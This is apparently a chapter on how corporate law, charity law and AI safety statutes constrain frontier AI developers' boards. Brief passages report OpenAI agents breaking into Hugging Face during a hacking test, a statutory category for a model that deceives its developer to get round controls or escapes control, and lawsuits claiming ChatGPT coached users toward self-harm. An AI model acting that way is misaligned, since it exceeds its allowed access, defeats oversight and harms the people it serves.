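Many American states passed constituency statutes during the hostile takeovers of the 1980s. Labour unions supported them, fearing that the buyers would cut jobs. A typical statute lets directors who are thinking of selling the company consider staff, suppliers, customers and local communities as well as shareholders, but doesn't require them to, so nobody can sue a director for ignoring these groups. New York's version adds that directors have no duty to give the groups any particular weight.

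A sale to a private equity firm is a good time for directors to use a constituency statute, because these firms aim to resell the company at a profit and so have strong reasons to cut costs. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita examined all 105 sizeable sales of public companies to private equity between 2000 and 2019 in which the company came under such a statute, across 18 states. They read the history of each negotiation and the full terms.

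The companies' leaders bargained well for shareholders and for themselves, and often secured promises that they would keep their jobs. In 95% of the sales they negotiated no limit on layoffs, and in the few sales with a limit, the staff had no right to enforce it. A few buyers promised to keep the headquarters where it was or to keep donating to local causes, but these promises were vague and nobody in the community could enforce them.

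All 105 companies came under a statute, so this sample alone can't show how the statutes changed the terms. But the effect on layoffs can't have been large, because only about five sales included any protection against them. Bebchuk and his colleagues accept that some staff may have had severance rights in their existing contracts, but argue that legislators passed the statutes because they thought such contracts weren't enough.

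The researchers found it unlikely that the directors acted as they did because they were unsure what the law allowed, worried about Delaware's rulings on company sales, needed to win a shareholder vote, or had absorbed the idea that shareholders come first. They think the directors had no reason to bargain for the staff, because any promise that cost the buyer money could have lowered the price of the directors' own shares.

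A sale is a hard test because departing directors won't have to face the staff again, and directors who expect to stay might behave better. But the pensioner is in a weaker position than those employees, whose unions had campaigned for the statutes and whose managers at least knew who they were.

### A duty that only shareholders can enforce

Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic or OpenAI's commercial arm, must balance the interests of a pensioner defrauded with the company's model against profit and the company's stated public benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors who approved a model without considering fraud victims would be neglecting that duty, but she couldn't sue them for it.

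Only shareholders can bring a case about the balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2%.

Anthropic's listing therefore made it much easier for its shareholders to sue. A 2% stake is worth $30 billion at the company's $1.5 trillion valuation, but since November 2026 about 24,100 shares, valued at the offer price, have been enough to sue. OpenAI is still private, so its shareholders would need about $17 billion of stock at its last valuation.

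The threshold has also become harder to avoid. Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) allowed holders of 2% to bring a derivative suit, which left room to argue that a smaller shareholder could bring some other kind of case. The present wording bars shareholders below the threshold from bringing any kind.

A shareholder with enough stock to sue would still find it hard to win. Directors meet their duty to the company and its shareholders if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. A board could release a model at once, delay it for six months or restrict it to vetted businesses, and any of these decisions would probably meet that standard.

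The law doesn't treat directors as conflicted just because they own shares. Dario Amodei, whose Anthropic shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price, could vote for a release that would raise their value.

Shareholders who proved that directors had approved a model without reading the safety team's report probably still couldn't recover money from them. Delaware lets a company's certificate of incorporation excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under the PBC statute, a failure to balance interests doesn't count as either unless the directors had a conflict of interest or the certificate provides otherwise. A judge might still order the board to stop the release.

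Shareholders would also have to find out what had happened. A PBC must report to them at least every two years on how it has promoted its stated benefit and the interests of the people it affects, but the board chooses the goals and how to measure them. The company doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its certificate or bylaws require that.

Few investors would want to sue on the pensioner's behalf anyway, because winning would make the company more careful and might reduce its earnings. But the low threshold for listed companies lets people with other motives sue. A charity for fraud victims could buy $2 million of Anthropic's shares and keep them as an investment, so its main expense would be lawyers. It would have to buy them before the board made the disputed decision, because Delaware requires anyone who sues on a company's behalf to have been a shareholder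 at the time.

The statute probably does more to protect cautious directors than to punish careless ones. Investors who thought a $2 billion delay was excessive would face the same threshold and lenient test. Weiss thinks even this protection adds little, because courts already accept such caution from ordinary boards and a startup can ask its investors to promise not to sue. He adds that investors in Silicon Valley startups rarely sue, because suing would damage their reputations. That reason is weaker for Anthropic now that anyone can buy its shares.

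### A British charity with 27 shares

An environmental charity has tried something similar in Britain. Section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to act in the way they honestly think most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders. In doing so, they must consider the long term, the interests of staff, suppliers and customers, and the company's effect on the community and the environment. Any shareholder, however few shares they have, can start a claim on the company's behalf, but they need a judge's permission to continue it.

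The charity ClientEarth, which owned 27 shares in the oil company Shell, asked the High Court in 2023 for permission to sue Shell's directors over their climate strategy. Investors with more than 12 million shares supported ClientEarth. The judge refused permission, and did so again after a hearing. He held that directors have to weigh many competing considerations and that courts are badly placed to do this for them. He also doubted that ClientEarth was suing for Shell's benefit rather than to advance its own campaign.

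ClientEarth had to argue that the strategy was bad for Shell, because section 172 requires directors to consider other people's interests as part of benefiting shareholders. A charity suing a Delaware PBC could argue that a decision was bad for the people it affected, which is a more natural argument for a charity. But a Delaware judge would have at least as much reason to leave the weighing to directors, because a PBC's directors must balance interests that no single measure covers.

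Section 172 also applies to the British company through which Google DeepMind operates. Alphabet owns all its shares, so a charity can't buy one. Large British companies must publish a yearly statement on how their directors considered these interests. Outsiders can read and criticise the statement but can't use it to bring a claim.

### How xAI stopped being a benefit corporation

A duty that comes with a type of company lasts only while the company remains that type. Musk set up xAI in Nevada in March 2023, according to the state's business register, SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023). It was a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC, and The Decoder reported that its stated purpose was to have a positive impact on society and the environment. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* chapter is stricter than Delaware's law in several ways.

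| | Delaware public benefit corporation | Nevada benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue over the directors' duty to consider others | Holders of 2% of the shares, or of $2 million worth if the company is listed and that is less | The company, any director, holders of 2% of a class of shares, holders of 5% of a parent company, and anyone else named in the articles |
| Report on the public benefit | At least every two years, to shareholders | Every year, to shareholders and on the company's website |
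| Vote needed to give up the status | A majority of the votes, unless the certificate requires more | Two-thirds of every class of shares, including classes that normally have no vote |

Even so, xAI gave up the status in May 2024, about 14 months after its formation. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* notes that Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI at the time. The two-thirds rule protects shareholders from one another, but it gave the public no protection from xAI's shareholders. Because the company was private, these were Musk and the people he had allowed to become shareholders. Few outsiders seem to have noticed, and a year later Fortune (2025) still named xAI as an example of an AI company with this status.

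The public may not have lost much when xAI stopped being a benefit corporation. Directors of a Nevada benefit corporation owe no duty to the people its stated benefit is supposed to help, and neither they nor the company has to pay damages for failing to create that benefit. The company must assess itself against an outside organisation's standard, but nobody outside has to check the assessment. Nevada also lets the directors of ordinary companies consider people other than shareholders. After the change, xAI's directors could still consider outsiders but no longer had to, and the company no longer had to publish a yearly report.

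Delaware also used to require a two-thirds vote for changes of this kind, according to a guide from the Association of American Law Schools (AALS, 2021). The legislature removed that rule in 2020. A Delaware company can now leave the form the way it makes most other changes to its certificate, with a proposal from the board and approval by a majority of the votes.

At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% of the general vote could be enough to approve a change to the company's PBC status, unless the certificate requires a larger majority. But the directors elected by the trust could refuse to propose the change, so the trust's power over the board protects that status better than the statute does. At OpenAI, the Foundation can refuse to consent to a change of mission.

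### Workers on the board

Larger German companies usually have managers who run the business and a supervisory board that appoints and can dismiss them. Once a company has more than 500 employees, they generally choose a third of the supervisory board, and above 2,000 they choose half. Even then, shareholders can outvote the employees' side, because they can choose the chair, who has a second vote in a tie. If a company leaves employees off the board, a trade union or works council can ask a court to rule on who should sit on it.

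If all of Anthropic's employees, about 5,300 people, worked in Germany, they would elect six of the twelve members of its supervisory board. That would give them a say in overseeing the company without having to persuade a judge that its directors had weighed employees' interests badly.

In a 1979 paper, Jensen and Meckling predicted that workers with this kind of power would use up a company's assets for their own benefit, and that investors would stop supplying capital. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining tested the prediction in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), using a change in German law. Until August 1994, the law gave workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board of almost every stock corporation, however small. A reform then exempted new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but older ones had to keep their worker directors.

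The economists compared companies incorporated shortly before the reform with those incorporated shortly after. Companies of different ages might differ for other reasons, such as the state of the economy when they started, so as a check they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, for which the rules had not changed.

The companies with worker directors invested more, not less, and outsourced less of their work. Their workers did not earn higher wages or receive a larger share of the profits, and the effect on profitability was unclear. Jensen and Meckling's prediction failed, at least where workers held a third of the seats. Worker directors with that share can question managers and see the accounts, but they can't outvote shareholders.

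Most of the companies affected by the reform were small, and works councils and unions also represent German workers. The results might not carry over to an AI developer where staff chose half the board and owned shares worth millions of dollars. A 2022 review of research on worker directors by Jäger, Shakked Noy and Schoefer also found mostly small effects or none.

Worker directors have no particular reason to protect outsiders. In September 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had it. Workers' representatives then held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board, and the state of Lower Saxony, a large shareholder, held two more. The people who breathed the fumes had no seat. The worker and state directors may well have known nothing about the software, since a supervisory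 board depends on managers for much of its information. But the workers and the state both wanted Volkswagen to sell many cars and keep its factories busy.

Germany also doesn't normally let staff at a company's foreign subsidiaries vote for employee representatives on its board. The European Union's highest court accepted this in 2017.

At an AI developer, a worker director might hear about a dangerous model from colleagues before any other director did. That could help fraud victims, provided the staff cared more about them than about the price of their own shares. Fan and Nguyen instead suggest changing corporate law to require AI startups to have a board committee on AI safety. Some directors would then have the job of asking about fraud victims, but the people who already choose the board would still choose those directors.

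### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

American states rely mainly on their attorneys general to enforce a charity's purpose. Members of the public generally can't sue to enforce it, and donors can sue only in limited circumstances.

Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in August 2024. He claimed they had broken a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit he had funded into a business, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. He asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and direct $150 billion in damages to charity, according to Fortune (2026). AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he also wanted Altman removed from OpenAI's board.

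In May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. They therefore never considered whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it and dismissed the claims.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust, so his claim was too late if it arose before August 2021. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), OpenAI argued that it had arisen by then, because his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit arm had existed since 2019. Musk replied that the breach wasn't complete, or that he hadn't known about it, until Microsoft's investment in 2023 removed the limits on investors' profits. The judge had twice refused to end the case early because she thought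 a jury should decide which account was right.

Time limits are awkward for this kind of claim because a charity can drift from its purpose in small steps. Someone who sued in 2019 would have had to object to a subsidiary that a nonprofit board fully controlled and whose investors could earn only limited returns. By 2023 there was more to object to, but the defendants could argue that the time limit began in 2019.

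There are good reasons for a limit, though. By 2024 investors had put billions of dollars into OpenAI on the understanding that its structure was lawful, and Musk had started a rival. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, told reporters that Musk had held back his claims so that he could use them as a weapon against a competitor.

Musk's motives don't settle whether OpenAI broke its promises, but his case suggests what sort of private person can get such a claim to trial. He had given enough money to have a plausible claim to standing, he could pay for years of litigation, and his own company stood to gain if he won. Someone who had donated $100 and had no business interest in the outcome would have had almost no chance of getting that far.

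Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, conclude that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce the rules for nonprofits. They expect any appeal to be decided on a narrow question, such as when a reasonable person would have realised that OpenAI had changed. Musk has vowed to appeal, but Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reported in the autumn that he hadn't yet done so. He had asked the judge for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal before his remaining claims, which concern competition between AI companies, were decided. She had not issued it, and had appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute.

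### Attorneys general and Danish supervisors

An attorney general can sue OpenAI without having given it money, and California's has ten years, instead of three, to sue over the misuse of charitable assets. He can also act before a change takes effect. In 2025, before Musk's lawsuit went to trial, he and Delaware's attorney general obtained conditions on OpenAI's restructuring without a trial. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's lawsuit.

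This power exists only because OpenAI began as a charity. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* warned the two officials that OpenAI's original restructuring plan would end their power to protect its charitable purpose on the public's behalf. Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX were never charities, so no attorney general has comparable power over them. Delaware's PBC statute gives the attorney general no role in enforcing the balance it requires.

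Denmark supervises nonprofit owners more routinely. Foundations control some of its largest companies, including Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg, and a founder who gives a company to such a foundation can't take it back. The Danish Business Authority oversees these foundations, and can investigate them and remove board members who neglect their duties. A board needs the authority's consent to change the founding charter, so it can't drop the foundation's purpose on its own, whereas Musk and his investors could vote to end xAI's public benefit status.

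Steen Thomsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School who has studied foundation-owned companies since the 1990s, has found that they do about as well financially as companies with ordinary owners. The principal-agent model implies that they should be badly run, because nobody on the foundation's board personally gains from their profits. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), he and three colleagues also found that these companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and keep the same owner for longer.

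Replacing managers less often could reflect patience or weak supervision. Successful founders may also be more likely to set up foundations, in which case their companies would have done well under any owner. Profitability shows that a board without owners can look after a business, but not that it would sacrifice profit to protect strangers.

Thomsen and Henry Hansmann also compared 113 Danish foundation-owned companies with one another, using data from 2003 to 2008. They measured how separate each foundation's board was from the people who ran its company, for example by whether the same people sat on both boards. The companies with more separate foundation boards were more profitable.

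The link may not be causal, since well-run foundations might do several things right at once. But it is a reason to worry about OpenAI, where most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. If overlap weakens a board's judgement even about profit, which everyone can measure, it could weaken its judgement about safety more.

### People with no seat and no contract

A public official could do more for the pensioner than anyone else in these arrangements, because the official can act without her having to buy shares, join the staff or prove that she was cheated. An official can also represent millions of people who will each lose too little to make hiring a lawyer worthwhile.

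Legislators could extend this protection by letting attorneys general enforce the duties of every PBC. This alone would achieve little, because an attorney general would face the same lenient test as a shareholder. Directors who had read the fraud report, had no conflict and released the model anyway would almost certainly win. An attorney general would do better with a narrower duty, such as OpenAI's rule that directors may consider only the mission when they decide about safety. The attorney general could then object to a board that had counted lost revenue as a reason for releasing the model, without arguing about how much weight the revenue deserved.

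Danish supervision has a similar weakness, because the authority protects whatever purpose the founder wrote down. If a foundation's purpose under its charter is to keep a brewery healthy, the charter gives the authority no mandate to protect people harmed by beer. A Danish supervisor for Anthropic's trust could check whether the trustees were pursuing the balance in Anthropic's charter, and could investigate without waiting for a shareholder to complain, but it would have to accept most of the balances the trustees might choose.

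All of these protections for outsiders depend on the type of organisation a founder picks. Meta has never been a PBC or a charity, and xAI was a benefit corporation for little more than a year. If the attorneys general are strict with OpenAI, founders starting an AI company next year will have a good reason not to begin with a nonprofit.

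## Laws that bind a developer whoever controls it

Legislators can regulate what a developer does while leaving its owners in control of the board, which is the division of labour Friedman wanted. A rule that developers must test their models applies to Meta and SpaceX as much as to Anthropic, and a founder can't escape it by choosing a different type of company.

### A fine on the $20 billion release

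The release described earlier earns shareholders $20 billion and carries a 1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster, which would also destroy their $1 trillion company. Another $8 billion of testing would halve the risk. Suppose a law requires those tests and lets a regulator fine a company up to 3% of its annual turnover for skipping them. If the company's turnover is $50 billion, the largest fine is $1.5 billion.

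| What the company does | Expected result for shareholders | Expected result for everyone, shareholders included |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the tests and escapes a fine | +$10 billion | −$80 billion |
| Skips the tests and pays the fine | +$8.5 billion | −$80 billion |
| Runs the tests, then releases the model | +$7 billion | −$38 billion |
| Doesn't release the model | 0 | 0 |

A board that cared only about shareholders would skip the tests and pay the fine. Skipping them is worth $3 billion to shareholders, so the fine deters the board only if turnover is above $100 billion and the regulator is certain to catch the company. If the regulator catches half of all breaches, turnover has to be above $200 billion.

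The European Union's AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of the previous year's turnover, or €15 million if that is more. Using the previous year's turnover helps companies that are growing fast. Anthropic's revenue was $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 and $33.2 billion in the same months of 2026, as Andrew Moran reported when the company listed. Three per cent of those figures is $75 million and about $1 billion.

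A fine for causing the disaster would achieve no more than liability does, because the bankrupt company couldn't pay it.

The European Commission also has the stronger power to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the board in the example saw more than a 30% chance that the Commission would block an untested model before it earned anything, shareholders would do better to pay for the tests. But the tested model's expected loss to everyone taken together is still $38 billion, so a duty to test isn't enough unless somebody can refuse the release.

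Suppose managers put the risk at 0.1% and an independent audit finds that it is 1%. Shareholders still expect to gain at 1%, so a board serving only them would go ahead, although society as a whole would now expect to lose. In a case like this, the audit protects the public only if a regulator, an insurer or the customers act on it.

Courts could make a company pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed punitive damages, which go beyond the victims' losses, for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. If the release had a 10% chance of causing one of these smaller accidents, damages of $100 billion would cancel the shareholders' expected gain, and a trillion-dollar company could probably raise that much. But the United States Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should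 rarely exceed nine times the actual loss. An accident that cost its victims $1 billion would then usually lead to at most about $9 billion in punitive damages, far too little to stop the release.

### What the statutes require

Four laws already cover the most capable general-purpose models or soon will.

| Law | Who enforces it | Largest fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
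| California, SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits in January 2028 |

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on models that pose "systemic risk", which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary code on how to comply. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and Meta refused to sign, but both still have to obey the Act.

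The American laws are very similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models in every state. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the strictest, the Illinois law that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million.

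A large developer in Illinois must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it will do about the danger. The attorney general can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. The developer therefore writes much of the rule that the state enforces, and can weaken it by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could have dropped its promise to pause development this way.

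These statutes do little for the pensioner who lost her savings to a fraudster. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits catastrophic risk to single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model that nobody is supervising, or a model that escapes control. This definition doesn't cover a criminal who uses a chatbot to cheat people one at a time.

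Even the break-in at Hugging Face might not have been an incident that a developer must report. Most of the reportable categories require deaths, injuries or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but it excludes tests designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the break-in qualified.

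Illinois will be the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework and the rest of the law's safety requirements, and the developer publishes a redacted report.

California set standards for AI auditors in two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Most California laws take effect on the following 1 January, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Newsom said the federal government should now pass strong national rules, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting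 new standards for third-party audits* (2026).

Members of the public can't sue under the three main state laws. The exception is for employees in California, where whistleblowers can sue a developer that violates their rights and can recover their legal fees, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its four commitments. Each company will:

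- monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for hacking that nobody intended;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them as well;
- designate an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that managers fix the problems.

The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as companies pressing ahead and policing themselves. The accord names no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so each company can choose an auditor it finds agreeable. The signatories accepted that it may later make sense to turn the accord's steps into law.

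A board committee like this adds the least at companies that already have guardians. Anthropic's board had a safety and risk committee in October, and OpenAI's Foundation has one that can halt a release. It could add more at Meta and SpaceX, where directors independent of management would see an outsider's findings. But Zuckerberg and Musk can replace directors who press those findings too hard.

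Breaking the accord is not illegal in itself. But a company that publicly claimed to have carried out the audits when it hadn't might violate SB 53's ban on materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

### Whether rules make owner control safe enough

Shareholders can be good at enforcing safety laws inside a company. If breaking a law costs more than obeying it, they have a financial reason to replace managers who break it, so nobody has to rely on a trustee's conscience. A law also binds a company's rivals, which a board can't do. OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave in 2023 because they could have continued the same work at Microsoft. A law that held back a dangerous model at both companies would have made that threat much weaker.

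The opposing view is that legislators know too little about AI and move too slowly to keep up with developers. The timetable supports this view, since Illinois will not require audits until 2028, while OpenAI and Anthropic both had models break into real organisations in 2026. Until the rules catch up, the public depends on what directors choose to do about dangers the law doesn't cover.

Current American laws fit the second view better. A $3 million fine is a thousandth of what shareholders in the example save by skipping the tests, and the developer decides what its framework promises. Two companies can both comply, one with a strict framework and the other with a lax one, because their boards chose differently. Much larger fines and a regulator that could refuse a release would make the board's motives matter less. Europe has gone further in that direction, though how much further depends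 on whether the Commission is willing to withdraw a popular model.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein would use regulation to encourage better boards. Regulators could inspect companies with an approved structure less often, or give them preference for government contracts. At the extreme, a federal agency could require every AI developer to have a charter, set conditions for its board, and revoke the charter if the company behaved dangerously. If only companies with an approved structure could develop AI, they would no longer have to compete with domestic rivals that put profit first.

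It is hard to know which structures deserve approval. McDonnell and Rozenshtein concede that the ones OpenAI and Anthropic use are still unproven, and the record of 2026 doesn't settle the question. Inspecting developers less in return for an unproven board could leave the public worse off.

An early draft of SB 813 offered a similar bargain. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), it would have protected developers from civil claims over harm caused by a model that a private body had certified. In the earlier example, full liability gave shareholders a reason to spend up to $2 billion on preventing the frauds, but with this immunity they would have reason to spend only enough to get the certificate. The bill changed a good deal before it became law.

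### What audits can do for a board that answers to everyone

Published thresholds and an annual audit would make it harder for a director to get a model released by scoring it generously on public safety. If the model had reached a test result that the framework named as dangerous, the director would have to explain the score. The Illinois auditor must list material deviations from the law's requirements and the company's reasons for them, which is close to the record of broken promises that critics of stakeholder boards want.

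But an audit might give a developer the wrong incentives. Like the teachers paid by their pupils' test scores, the developer would have reason to concentrate on what the auditor checks and to write a framework that is easy to comply with.

The rules on whistleblowers may help more than the audits. Illinois requires large developers to let safety staff report dangers anonymously, and to pass the reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter, except anyone a report accuses. A warning passed to directors this way would probably count as formal board material, which shareholders can normally obtain before suing in Delaware. This would help shareholders hold the board of any Delaware company to account, including the boards of Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm.

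Guardians could benefit too, since an audit report would tell Anthropic's trustees what to ask the company about.

### Nonprofits ask a judge to stop development

Without a statute written for outsiders, four nonprofit groups have tried to restrain AI developers in court. On 12 November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that much of their evidence comes from the companies' own leaders, including Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that AI goes very badly.

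The nonprofit groups are suing under California's unfair competition law. They argue that the companies' business practices create a public nuisance, meaning harm to public health and enjoyment (Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*).

A private group can sue under that law only if it has lost money or property because of the practice. The four say they had to divert resources from other work to respond to the threat from AI. That argument has a decent chance in California, where the state Supreme Court held in 2023 that a doctors' association could sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time responding to one of Aetna's policies. Federal courts are stricter. In 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a group can't gain standing merely by spending money to oppose something.

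Even if the groups had standing, they would have to persuade a judge to halt an entire industry over harm that mostly hasn't happened yet. The case was still pending when Anthropic listed a week later, and no ruling on standing had been reported by early December.

Attorneys general can sue without showing that they have lost anything. The Florida Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, relies on the state's authority to enforce consumer protection law in the public interest. In September Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was still pending in November. A coalition of 42 attorneys general was also investigating the company, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). In October eight states sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves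 or others. The states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values.

These officials could ask a court to stop a model, which the AI safety statutes don't let them do. They could also help the pensioner, because consumer protection law has no threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion. But an order against OpenAI alone would leave its rivals free to continue. OpenAI's spokesperson responded to Florida similarly, saying that policies should apply to the entire industry. The nonprofits' lawsuit avoids that problem by naming five companies, regardless of whether a founder, a foundation or a trust chooses most of the board.
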